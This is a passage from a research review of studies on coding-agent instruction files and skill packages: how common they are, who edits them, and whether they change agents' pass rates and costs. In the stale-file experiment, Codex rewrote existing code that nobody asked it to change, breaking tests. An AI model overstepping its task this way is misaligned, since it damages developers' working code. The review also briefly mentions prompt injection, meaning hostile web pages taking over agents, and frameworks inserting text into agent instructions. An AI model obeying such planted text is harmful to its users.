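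The choice of categories also affects the results. Zarzycki relabelled the files with the 16 types used by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, and Haiku labelled 78.5% of files as containing build-and-run instructions. Correcting for its tendency to assign too many types lowered the estimate to 49%, with an error range of 27% to 61%. In the newer scheme, 87.6% of repositories include something about building, the environment or delivery. That category is broader, but a range this wide means the topic rankings are of little use. The human check didn't cover the label for reasons, though it is probably easier to judge whether a sentence gives a reason than to choose its topic.

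In every study, security seems to appear in only a minority of files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found it in 14.8% of files in 2025, and testing in 75.9%. The corrected figure for security in the census is 28%. The higher figure may reflect a growing interest in security, or popular projects may write about it more.

#### Projects with two sets of instructions

Maintainers of the 598 repositories with two separate files have to keep them consistent. Shanto and colleagues found a conflict in Dawarich, a location-tracking application, where AGENTS.md instructs agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Developers who use different agents on the project could therefore get differently formatted code.

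Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction formats in the same repository. In 83.9% of pairs, the guidance was equivalent or compatible. In the other 16.1%, an agent would act differently depending on which file it read, though it could always follow both sections together. Half of all pairs applied to different folders or components, where different instructions may be correct, so 16.1% probably overstates the share that are mistakes.

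When a repository has both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, the topics they cover overlap almost completely (a median of 0.929, where 1 is identical), but their headings overlap much less (0.273). One file may have a section called "Running tests" and the other "Test commands", so a developer who updates one could easily miss the matching section in the other file.

### Who edits the files

Agents now make a visible share of the edits to these files. Some agents sign their commits (recorded changes to a repository), either with a co-author line in the commit message or through the author's e-mail address. Zarzycki calls these commits AI-marked. They make up 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that changed the files. Of the instruction sets with a usable history, 17.7% first appeared in an AI-marked commit and 36.4% later received an AI-marked edit.

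These markers don't identify who wrote which text. Suppose the maintainer of the JavaScript library tells Claude Code to add the rule against publishing by hand and commit the change. The commit is AI-marked, although a person decided on the rule and perhaps dictated its wording. If the maintainer instead asks an agent to draft the release section and then commits it from a code editor, the commit has no marker, although an agent wrote every line. A marker also applies to the whole commit, which may contain text from both a person and an agent.

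Tools also differ in whether they sign commits by default. Among adopters with any AI-marked commit in their latest 100, 88.0% have at least one signed by Claude. The markers may therefore be a better indicator of where people use Claude than of where agents edit instructions. This could be why AI-marked commits created 22.7% of CLAUDE.md files but only 13.5% of AGENTS.md files.

Of the repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI, while only 59 repositories require it. Among those with rules on pull-request descriptions, more require disclosure of AI use (5.8%) than prohibit it (1.9%). Two projects that rely on agents equally can therefore leave very different records of AI use.

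Text left by generators confirms that AI markers in commits miss many generated drafts. Claude Code and Codex each have an `/init` command that drafts an instruction file, and 948 instruction sets (15.8%) contain wording or headings typical of these drafts. Zarzycki's totals imply that at least two-thirds of the 948 first appeared in a commit without an AI marker. In total, 33.1% of instruction sets either first appeared in an AI-marked commit or contain traces of generators, tools or shared text, a sign that some of their text didn't start with the project's own developers. This group includes guidelines that people copied from other projects as well as AI-generated text.

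#### Text that frameworks insert

In 93 instruction sets (1.6%), a framework or development tool had automatically written part of the text. The most common source is Next.js, a framework for building websites. Running its local server can add a block to the instruction file warning that the framework's programming interfaces may differ from what the model learned in training. Zarzycki found this block in 44 repositories. Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and the beads issue tracker insert similar blocks.

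The Next.js warning addresses a real problem, because a model may have learned from code written for an older version. But it also shows that an outside company's software can add text that agents load in every session. The developer's name may be on the commit even if they never read that text.

#### How many people maintain a file

In most projects, very few people seem to maintain the instruction file. Shanto and colleagues traced 448 files through 943 pull requests. On average, a file's most active contributor made 96.2% of its recorded edits for AGENTS.md, 91.0% for CLAUDE.md and 88.5% for Copilot's instruction files. At least half of the files in each format had only one recorded author.

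These averages exaggerate the concentration. The median file had two recorded edits, and 40.4% of files had only one, which gives a single contributor 100% of the edits. The records also come only from pull requests that agents submitted, so they omit changes that people committed directly. Still, few of these files probably have several regular editors. A contributor who makes nearly all the edits may not have the right to approve them, since that depends on the project's rules.

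#### How maintenance has changed

Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found that in 2025, half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed since their creation and another 23% had changed once. In the census a year later, 80.0% of AGENTS.md files had more than one commit. Part of the difference is due to age, since most of the earlier files were only months old.

Edits mostly make the files longer. Shanto and colleagues counted 4,297 headings added and 1,099 removed. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues read 169 commits to the ten most frequently edited files and found that 78 added instructions to existing sections, while 23 removed some. In one removal, the maintainers of the logging program rsyslog told agents to stop running a style-checking script. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also described short bursts of small additions in their larger sample. If nobody removes old instructions, they stay in the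 context window on every call, and only experiments can show how much harm they do.

When developers update these files depends on the format. Shanto and colleagues found that 65.2% of CLAUDE.md updates came in the same pull request as a code change, while 52.5% of AGENTS.md updates were standalone. For Copilot's files, 48.2% of updates came within two weeks after an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. Developers seem to sometimes write a rule after an agent gets something wrong, as Anthropic recommends, but the timing doesn't prove that the failure prompted the edit.

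### How many skills are public

Estimates of the number of public skills vary even more than estimates of adoption. The largest is from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures how well agents perform with skills. Its inventory lists 2,014,000 entries, compared with about 37,000 in a January 2026 snapshot.

The total includes duplicates. Li and colleagues removed repeated entries within each type of source, then added up 234,896 skills found directly on GitHub and similar sources, 1,773,213 from marketplaces (sites that list skills for download) and 5,891 from partners. A skill listed both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice. The marketplace entries alone number nearly 1.8 million, so this overlap can account for at most about 241,000 entries, or 12% of the total. Copies with a different name or small edits could inflate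 the number further.

Other studies count far fewer skills because they require some sign of an audience. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched only repositories with more than three stars and some recent activity, and found 296,051 candidate skill files by April 2026. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) started with 133,149 skills from the marketplace skills.sh. Of the 123,319 in English, fewer than half had at least ten downloads a week, and a download doesn't show that an agent opened the skill.

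Most public skills are small. Li and colleagues downloaded about 767,000 of them and found that the median SKILL.md was 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 1,200 tokens. A median instruction set of 818 words is probably about the same size. The middle half of the files range from about 600 to 2,300 tokens, long enough that loading in stages saves space in most cases.

The third stage of progressive disclosure, however, often has nothing to load. SKILL.md is the only file in 59.9% of the folders, and 86.4% contain at most five files. Huang and colleagues found scripts in 14.6% of the skills they studied. The `release-library` folder, with its script and reference document, is therefore more elaborate than the typical public skill, which is a single file of instructions.

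Li and colleagues also scored public skills on completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average was 6.2 out of 12. The skills in their performance test averaged 10.1, so the test used much better skills than a user would find by choosing a public skill at random.

### What skills leave out

Most skills do not include instructions for checking the result. Huang and colleagues classified the contents of 84,200 skills and found that 92.5% describe what the skill does, 49.6% explain how to recover from a failure, and 35.2% include a verification step. In the `release-library` skill, the step that runs the checking script covers both verification and recovery.

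Hong and colleagues also found that most skills lack a validation step. They collected advice on writing skills from 29 web sources and kept the recommendations supported by most of the sources that addressed each point. They called each departure from a recommendation a "skill smell", after "code smells", the programming term for signs of trouble in code. They checked for 26 of these smells in 238 skills, each from a different repository with at least 8,000 stars. An automated detector found no validation step in 69% of the files. In a subset of 53 that two of the authors labelled by hand, 81% lacked one. Together with Huang and colleagues' figure of 64.8%, these results suggest that about two-thirds to four-fifths of skills contain no instruction for the agent to check its work.

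Estimates of how often files include recovery steps differ. Hong and colleagues found error-handling sections in 18.5% of files, compared with the 49.6% above. They labelled whole sections, so they were less likely to count a short instruction such as "if the upload fails, try again" than Huang and colleagues, who labelled individual paragraphs, lists and tables.

Some skills also lack the information an agent needs to select them. Huang and colleagues found that 28.9% of skills had no statement of when to use them. Hong and colleagues judged 32% of descriptions incomplete because they omitted what the skill does, when to use it, or useful keywords. An agent may therefore fail to open a skill with good instructions if its description is vague.

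The overall count of smells is less informative, because a smell is a departure from published advice and the study didn't test whether such departures make agents do worse. The detector found an average of 10.5 smells per file, and only one of the 238 skills had none. The most common smell, in 94% of files, is the lack of any guidance to stop the agent from finding reasons to skip a required step. When nearly every skill in popular repositories departs from a piece of advice, the advice may be wrong, or it may matter only for long and difficult tasks.

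The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged 8% of files for offering several tools without recommending one, compared with 36% in the hand-labelled subset. It seems to overcount warnings without a prominent heading, which it found in 81% of files, compared with 57% in the hand-labelled subset. The results for missing validation steps deserve more confidence because a separate study with different methods found similar results.

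### How skills change

Many skills never change after their authors publish them. Of the 238 skills that Hong and colleagues collected, 96 (40%) had only one commit.

Huang and colleagues studied how skills develop, so they kept only those with more than three commits. This filter and the removal of duplicates reduced 296,051 candidates to 84,200 skills, with 750,898 related commits. Their results therefore exclude skills that someone wrote once and forgot. Even among the skills they kept, 58.5% had fewer than five edits after their creation. Only 4% had more than 20, and most of these included scripts, reference documents or project-specific material.

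Most consecutive edits were close together, with 83.1% a week or less apart and only 6.0% more than a month apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers adjust a skill soon after first using it and then leave it alone. That seems plausible, but their data ended in April 2026, about six months after Anthropic introduced the format, so there had been little time for long gaps.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to label the edits to 5,628 skills with more than ten commits each. Its labels for the type of change matched human labels about 82% of the time. Steps for carrying out the task accounted for 18.6% of the changes, background guidance for 14.7%, recovery instructions for 7.1%, and verification steps for 4.7%.

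The low figure for verification may reflect how few skills include verification steps, rather than neglect during maintenance. Task steps get about four times as many edits as verification steps, but they may also appear in nearly three times as many skills. The edits do show that developers rarely add the missing checks later. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues followed 142 skills over 35 weeks and found no sign that smells, including missing validation steps, became less common.

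Half of all changes improve a skill that already works, mostly by adding detail or making it easier for agents to find. One change to a design skill, for instance, added words about data visualization to its description so that agents would open it for those requests. About 13% of changes simplify a skill or remove something from it, and only 2.4% reorganize its structure. Like instruction files, skills mostly grow through small additions.

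Edits intended to make a skill safer are uncommon, and most don't change the number of serious warnings from security scanners. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on skills before and after 876 such edits. One scanner reported fewer serious warnings after 15.2% of the edits and more after 12.5%, while the other reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Some of the edits may have fixed problems that the scanners can't detect, but a commit message describing a security improvement is weak evidence that the skill has become safer.

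## Controlled experiments on repository instruction files

The most direct way to test an instruction file is to give an agent the same task with and without it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did this for 438 programming tasks and four combinations of agent and model. Developer-written files raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while model-written files lowered it slightly. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, and both kinds of file raised costs.

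Other experiments complicate this result. In one, AGENTS.md made an agent faster. In another, agents followed outdated files so closely that some broke working code. The evidence so far suggests that instruction files affect how agents work much more than whether the finished code passes its tests.

### Completing tasks with and without a file

The four combinations of agent and model were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Three hundred of the tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real GitHub issues from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file written by its developers, so Gloaguen and colleagues could use them to test only model-written files. They therefore built a second collection, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories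 whose developers had committed an instruction file.

Each CTXBENCH task comes from a past pull request. The researchers returned the repository to its state before the change and asked the agent to make the change. An attempt passed only if every test passed, including the project's own. Many of the pull requests had thin descriptions and no tests, so Codex with GPT-5.2 wrote a detailed task description and new tests for each one. The researchers then reviewed these and edited the tests for 25 tasks because those tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need.

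To get the model-written files, the researchers had each model run its tool's setup command, such as `/init`. Each agent then attempted each task once per condition. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
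| SWE-bench Lite, model's file | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| CTXBENCH, no file | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| CTXBENCH, model's file | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| CTXBENCH, developer's file | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

The 2.4-point gain from developers' files amounts to 13 more passes in 552 attempts. Its p-value is 0.21, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the files had no effect. That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points, which makes a large benefit unlikely but is consistent with a modest one or none. Three of the four agents did better with the developer's file, while Claude Code did slightly worse.

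The average pass rate was 0.5 points lower with model-written instruction files on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and about 2 points lower on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37). Neither difference is statistically significant, so these results don't show that the files do harm.

Gloaguen and colleagues also report that developers' files outperformed model-written ones by 7%. They don't explain the calculation, but the 7% seems to be a relative difference, because the averages in the table differ by 4.2 points, which is about 7% of 57.8. The paper's 2.4%, 0.5% and 2% are all percentage points. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but it is one of three comparisons on the same tasks and wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. It is moderate evidence that a developer's file is better than the output of `/init`.

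The evidence on cost is stronger. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. Agents also took an average of 2.5 more steps on SWE-bench Lite and 3.9 more on CTXBENCH (a step is one action, such as running a command). Developers' files raised the cost by an average of 19% across the four agents, although the paper describes the increase as "at most 19%". The cost per task rose by 42% for Codex with GPT-5.2, from $0.38 to $0.54, and by about 6% to 15% for the other three agents.

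### What the agents did differently

A file could fail to help because agents ignore it. To check this, Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to sort the commands in the agents' logs by program and purpose, and found that agents mostly followed the files' instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Part of that gap must come from the projects themselves, since projects that use `uv` are more likely to mention it in their files. But on the same tasks, agents also used project-specific tools more often with a file than without one.

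Agents given an instruction file ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. The two GPT models also used more tokens for reasoning. Developer-written files raised GPT-5.2's average number of reasoning tokens by 20%.

The repository overview, a common part of these files, didn't help agents find the right code faster. The researchers counted the steps before an agent first opened or edited a file that the real pull request had changed. Instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce this number for any of the agents. They increased it for GPT-5.1 mini because the model searched for and read the instruction file, sometimes repeatedly, even though the harness had already put the text in its context window.

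Overviews may fail because they repeat what an agent can find elsewhere. To test this, the researchers deleted the other documentation, including example code, from the repositories after the models had written their files. They left out Claude Code to save money. Without the other documentation, model-written files raised the pass rate by an average of 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. A model-written file is probably most useful in a repository with little documentation, where it explains what a newcomer would otherwise have to work out from the code.

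Stronger models didn't write consistently better files, and swapping the setup prompts of Codex and Claude Code had no consistent effect. Removing the testing section from model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, without significantly changing the pass rate.

The experiment may hide some benefits of instruction files for two reasons. First, its rewritten task descriptions are unusually clear, so they leave less for the file to supply than a developer's one vague sentence would. Rewriting the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way raised GPT-5.2's pass rate without a file from 57.0% to 70.8%. Second, tests can't detect much of what these files ask for. Most of the adopters in Zarzycki's census had rules on code conventions, and an agent can ignore a naming convention and still pass every test. A team that wrote its file to get consistent code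 may therefore be getting it, even if the pass rate doesn't change.

### A study in which agents finished sooner

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that the files save time. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 tasks from 10 repositories, with and without each repository's AGENTS.md. As in CTXBENCH, the tasks came from past pull requests, and a language model wrote the descriptions.

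| | Mean without file | Mean with file | Change in mean | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 162.94 | 129.91 | −20.3% | −28.6% |
| Output tokens | 5,745 | 4,591 | −20.1% | −16.6% |
| Input tokens | 353,010 | 318,652 | −9.7% | +3.4% |

The reductions in time and output tokens are statistically significant, though Lulla and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The change in input tokens is not significant. Mean input fell while the median rose slightly, which suggests that the file prevented some very long runs but didn't reduce input in a typical one. The runs also used less than 2% as many output tokens as input tokens.

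The researchers looked at the output for 50 randomly chosen tasks and confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt at each, but they didn't test whether the code was correct. This rules out empty or aborted runs, but an agent can also finish sooner because it skips a check or misses part of the problem. The study therefore shows that Codex worked faster with the file, but not that it did the same work.

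### Why the two studies disagree

| | Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | Lulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex (two models), Qwen Code | Codex (one model) |
| Tasks | 138, with an average change of 119 lines | 124, each at most 100 lines in 5 files |
| Instruction files | Any with a suitable project and tasks | Only those covering conventions, structure and a project description |
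| Measures of effort | Steps and dollars | Time and tokens |
| Average effect | 3.3 more steps, 19% higher cost | 20% less time, 20% fewer output tokens |
| Correctness | Every test had to pass | Not tested |

Only one of the studies measured correctness, so their results can't conflict there, but they do seem to conflict on effort. The studies measured effort differently, but that can't fully explain the conflict. In the study by Lulla and colleagues, the mean numbers of input, cached input and output tokens all fell, so the average task must have become cheaper at any fixed set of token prices. In the other study, Codex with a closely related model became more expensive.

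Lulla and colleagues speculate that agents spend less time exploring because AGENTS.md describes the project's structure in advance, but they didn't analyse the agents' logs. Gloaguen and colleagues did analyse logs, and found that agents explored more with an instruction file and reached the relevant code no sooner. That counts against the explanation, although it may still hold for smaller changes and for files chosen because they describe the project well.

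*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports an experiment meant to settle the disagreement. It tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories, with three runs per task in each condition. Agents worked with or without the context file, and in a further condition they could look up project documentation when they needed it. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without the file and 25 with it, while Codex passed 30 of 51 without it and 29 with it. These results agree with the larger study but add little precision. Khatri's simulation found that an experiment this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

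Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagree because they chose tasks of different difficulty for their agents. A file can change the result only for a borderline task, which the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, 6 were borderline for just one of them, which is a good reason to screen tasks separately for each agent. But task difficulty is a poor explanation of the disagreement, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure whether agents passed their tasks. Khatri also says the other study used Claude agents, although half of its combinations used Codex.

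The results from opshin, a compiler and one of the three repositories, are more informative. Its AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it in the prompt, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The warning could plausibly have saved time by discouraging full test runs, but the comparison covers only five tasks (p = 0.125 for the time), Khatri found the difference after the main analysis, and Codex was no faster with the file.

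Perhaps the effect on cost depends on the instructions in a file. A warning about slow tests saves time, while an instruction to test thoroughly adds time, which fits the savings Gloaguen and colleagues got by removing the testing section. This explanation for the disagreement is conjecture, because nobody has run both sets of files on the same tasks. The studies used different tasks, files and measures, and a saving in time is not evidence of better code.

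### Differences between repeated runs

Agents' time and cost vary widely even on the same task, so a single comparison can mislead. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) gives an example from a small test for the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format. Griffiths made two copies of the repository for a VS Code extension and added a twelve-line AGENTS.md to one. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent then did two tasks in each copy.

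With one run per condition, AGENTS.md seemed to make the harder task, adding a command across two files, 44% slower and 41% more expensive. The result reversed when Griffiths ran each condition five times and compared the medians. The runs with AGENTS.md were then 9% to 10% better on time and cost for that task. On a vaguer request for a utility function, they took 27% less time, cost 24% less, and produced 26% smaller changes. Griffiths credits the smaller changes to an instruction to stay within the scope of the task.

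The larger gain on the vaguer task fits the idea that a file helps more when the request leaves things out, but two tasks are too few to confirm it. Griffiths puts more weight on the wasteful runs. On the harder task, two of the five runs without the file lost time re-exploring the repository or built a production version that nobody had asked for, while none of the five runs with the file did either. This could easily be luck, because if two of the ten runs were going to waste work regardless of the file, both would fall in the group without it 22% of the time.

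Griffiths gives no uncertainty intervals or results for individual runs, and the publisher has an interest in the format's success. The reversal is the most valuable result because it doesn't depend on whether AGENTS.md works. It should make readers wary of any developer's report that compares one run with another.

### Whether the choice of rules matters

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a file of randomly chosen rules as a control, which the other experiments lack. They tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked GitHub issues. They first ran every task three times without rules and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice, because results on the others were less likely to change.

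| Contents of CLAUDE.md | Pass rate (58 tasks) |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Rules the researchers selected as good practice | 63.8% |
| Three rule files drawn at random from public projects | 63.8% |
| Popular public rules | 60.3% |
| The same popular rules with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |

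The random files did exactly as well as the selected rules, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules matters far more than their content, perhaps because any set of instructions prompts the model to work more carefully.

The evidence for this is weak, even for the claim that rules help at all. No single comparison with the no-rules condition is statistically significant. With the random files, the agent solved 12 tasks it had failed without rules and failed 4 it had solved (p = 0.077). Zhang and colleagues instead point out that all seven sets of rules they tried beat the baseline, which they say has a probability of 0.008 by chance. But that calculation treats the seven results as independent, although they all share one baseline. An unlucky run without rules would make every set look helpful.

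The next experiment in the same paper suggests that this is at least partly what happened. With no rules, the agent passed 60.3% of the same 58 tasks, six more tasks than it passed without rules in the first experiment. Measured against this second baseline, the selected and random rules lead by two tasks instead of eight.

Even the full gain of eight tasks would raise the pass rate on all 500 tasks by only 1.6 points if results on the 442 excluded tasks stayed the same. That is close to the effect of developers' files on CTXBENCH.

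The random control also leaves out the information that a project's own file can supply. Zhang and colleagues collected 679 rule files and classified 64.9% of the rules as project-specific, such as rules that state where a key is stored. They built their experiments around the other kinds, which could apply to any project. Their results are therefore relevant to general advice like "handle edge cases", which a capable model may follow without being told, and not to project-specific instructions like `make test-web`.

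Adding more rules did not visibly lower average pass rates, which stayed between 59% and 67% with 1 to 50 rules. The choice of rules caused more variation than their number. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise found that a file's length had no clear effect on pass rates or cost. Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines could still be sound, since neither study measured how reliably agents follow each line of a long file.

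#### Prohibitions and positive instructions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang and colleagues tested 18 rules on 35 tasks by removing one rule at a time from the full set. The pass rate fell by more than 5 points when they removed any of three prohibitions: don't refactor unrelated code, don't add new dependencies, and don't change unrelated files. Removing any of four positive instructions, such as to follow the code style or read the test files, raised it by more than 5 points. Removing any of the other 11 rules made little difference.

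With 35 tasks, a change of more than 5 points can come from just two tasks. The pattern is significant at that threshold (p = 0.029) but not at 10 points (p = 0.25), and a test without a threshold gives p ≈ 0.13. Only the rule against refactoring unrelated code had a significant effect on its own. Agents completed seven fewer tasks without it (p = 0.016), but this result would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

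That rule is worth trying anyway, since it is easy to add and Griffiths saw smaller changes with a similar instruction. But the experiment doesn't justify rewriting every instruction as a prohibition. It also measures the effect on test results, not whether anything enforces the prohibition.

#### Which sections to include

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, compared five kinds of content: a repository overview, function descriptions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the project. For each of the 31 possible combinations and each of five small Python libraries, a model wrote an AGENTS.md from the original code, then had to rebuild the library in a folder containing only that file. Two models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4, did this once per case, for a total of 310 rebuilds.

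Most of the rebuilt libraries compiled, but none of Gemma 4's and about 13% of GPT-5.4's passed all of the original tests. For GPT-5.4, each kind of content appeared in the files for 80 rebuilds. Of the 80 with rebuilding steps, 13 passed all the tests, compared with 10 for testing, 9 for function descriptions, 6 for overviews and 5 for implementation details.

These differences are too small to rank the sections. Each rebuild counts towards every kind of content in its file, and the models sometimes included material that belonged to another category. The task also differs from ordinary use, as Polandra and colleagues acknowledge. An agent normally has the code and needs the file only for what the code doesn't show. In this test the file was the agent's only source, so there was no condition without a file.

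### When the file is out of date

All these experiments used files that were supposed to be correct. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested what happens when the code has changed but the file hasn't. It cites Treude and Baltes, who checked 356 public repositories and found that 23.0% had instruction files that seemed to mention deleted code. Well-run projects have the same problem. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React framework, one of its skill files still gave the version as 18 for 13 days.

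Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages where the code used Python's logging system. Each of the 16 conflicts appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's own preference couldn't decide the result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The request didn't mention conventions, and each feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's.

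The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in only 4.2%. In 79 of 80 runs, Claude Code's final reply pointed out the conflict between the file and the code, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs matched the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 replies. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

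The remedy was one sentence in the user's personal instruction file. When documentation and code disagree, it tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list the inconsistencies in its final reply. Xu and Wu ran each agent on every project twice with the sentence and twice without it, for 320 runs in total.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
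| Choices that match the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

The share of choices that match the code rose by 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). This is by far the largest effect in any of these experiments and the clearest evidence that a line in an instruction file can control what an agent does. The test pass rate rose much less, entirely because Codex stopped rewriting code.

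Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the text reaches the model. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority than instructions, so that a hostile web page or file can't take over the agent. The added sentence also arrives as an instruction, so it can compete with the outdated line. The results fit this account but don't prove it, because no condition presented the same outdated text as tool output. The agents might also follow the file because its lines read like commands, or because they treat a written rule as evidence of how the project is meant to change.

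Sometimes that assumption is correct. For example, a team may have decided to move from `print` to logging and updated AGENTS.md while most of its old code still uses `print`. An agent with the new sentence would probably copy the old code, because the sentence has it follow the code when the two conflict. Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file was outdated. A team in the middle of such a change could state the exception in AGENTS.md, for example "use logging in new code, even where existing modules use `print`", though nobody has tested whether that would override the sentence in a developer's personal file. The request to list inconsistencies is useful in either case, because the team can use the list to find the line to correct.

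## Controlled experiments on skill packages

Curated skills have raised agents' pass rates much more than instruction files have, at least on tasks that call for specialist knowledge. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues measured an average rise from 33.9% to 50.5%. In a similar test of public skills in software repositories, the average score was almost unchanged, at 76.6% without the skills and 76.9% with them. The two tests differed in the kinds of tasks and the quality of the skills, which probably explains most of the gap.

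### How SkillsBench works

Li and colleagues published the first edition in February 2026. The rise from 33.9% to 50.5% comes from a later edition, which has 87 tasks in eight fields and 18 configurations, each pairing a harness with a model.

One task asks the agent to find river stations at risk of flooding, using streamflow data from the US Geological Survey. The test runs like this:

1. The benchmark's software builds a fresh container, an isolated computing environment with the same programs and data every time.
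2. The agent receives written instructions that don't mention any skill. In one of the two conditions, the container also has a folder of skills for the task, and the agent has to choose and open them itself.
3. When the agent finishes, a script tests the output. No person or model judges it.
4. Each configuration makes three attempts at each task in each condition, for a total of 18 × 87 × 2 × 3 = 9,396 attempts.

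Without the skill, agents tended to use simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The skill names the distribution that the Geological Survey uses and the functions that fit it. With the skill, 68.5% of attempts passed.

This comparison is only useful if the skill doesn't contain the answer, so contributors had to supply skills that cover a whole class of problems and weren't written for the benchmark. An automated check rejected skills that included a task's filenames, constants, expected outputs or exact solution commands. Maintainers then reviewed the submissions by hand and kept 87 of 400.

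Among the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues still found skills that state the exact file format the tests check or a property the tests require of the result. Such details can matter in real work too, but part of the gain may come from telling agents what they need to pass the tests.

### What the curated skills added

All 18 configurations did better with skills. The table shows six of them and the overall mean. Values are percentages, except for the gain, which is in percentage points. OpenHands is an open-source harness that works with models from many companies.

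| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
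| Mean of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieved. It divides the rise in the pass rate by the distance between the starting rate and 100%. For Claude Code with Opus 4.7:

(61.2 − 43.0) / (100 − 43.0) = 18.2 / 57.0 = 31.9%

The skills therefore closed just under a third of the gap to a perfect score. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands gained fewer points but started higher, so its normalised gain is slightly larger. Normalised gain can exaggerate small changes near the top of the scale, where a rise from 98% to 99% would count as a 50% gain, so readers need to consider the point gain as well.

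The averages seem to include some partial credit, but this makes little difference. When only fully solved attempts count, the success rate rises 16.4 points, from 31.3% without skills to 47.7% with them.

Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7), with software engineering also near the bottom (11.6). Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where models learned little of the specialist procedure in training. That is plausible, but each field has only 5 to 16 tasks, so the order of the fields in between is uncertain.

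The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by an average of 67 points and account for 46% of the total improvement across all 87 tasks. The other 77 tasks gained about 10 points on average.

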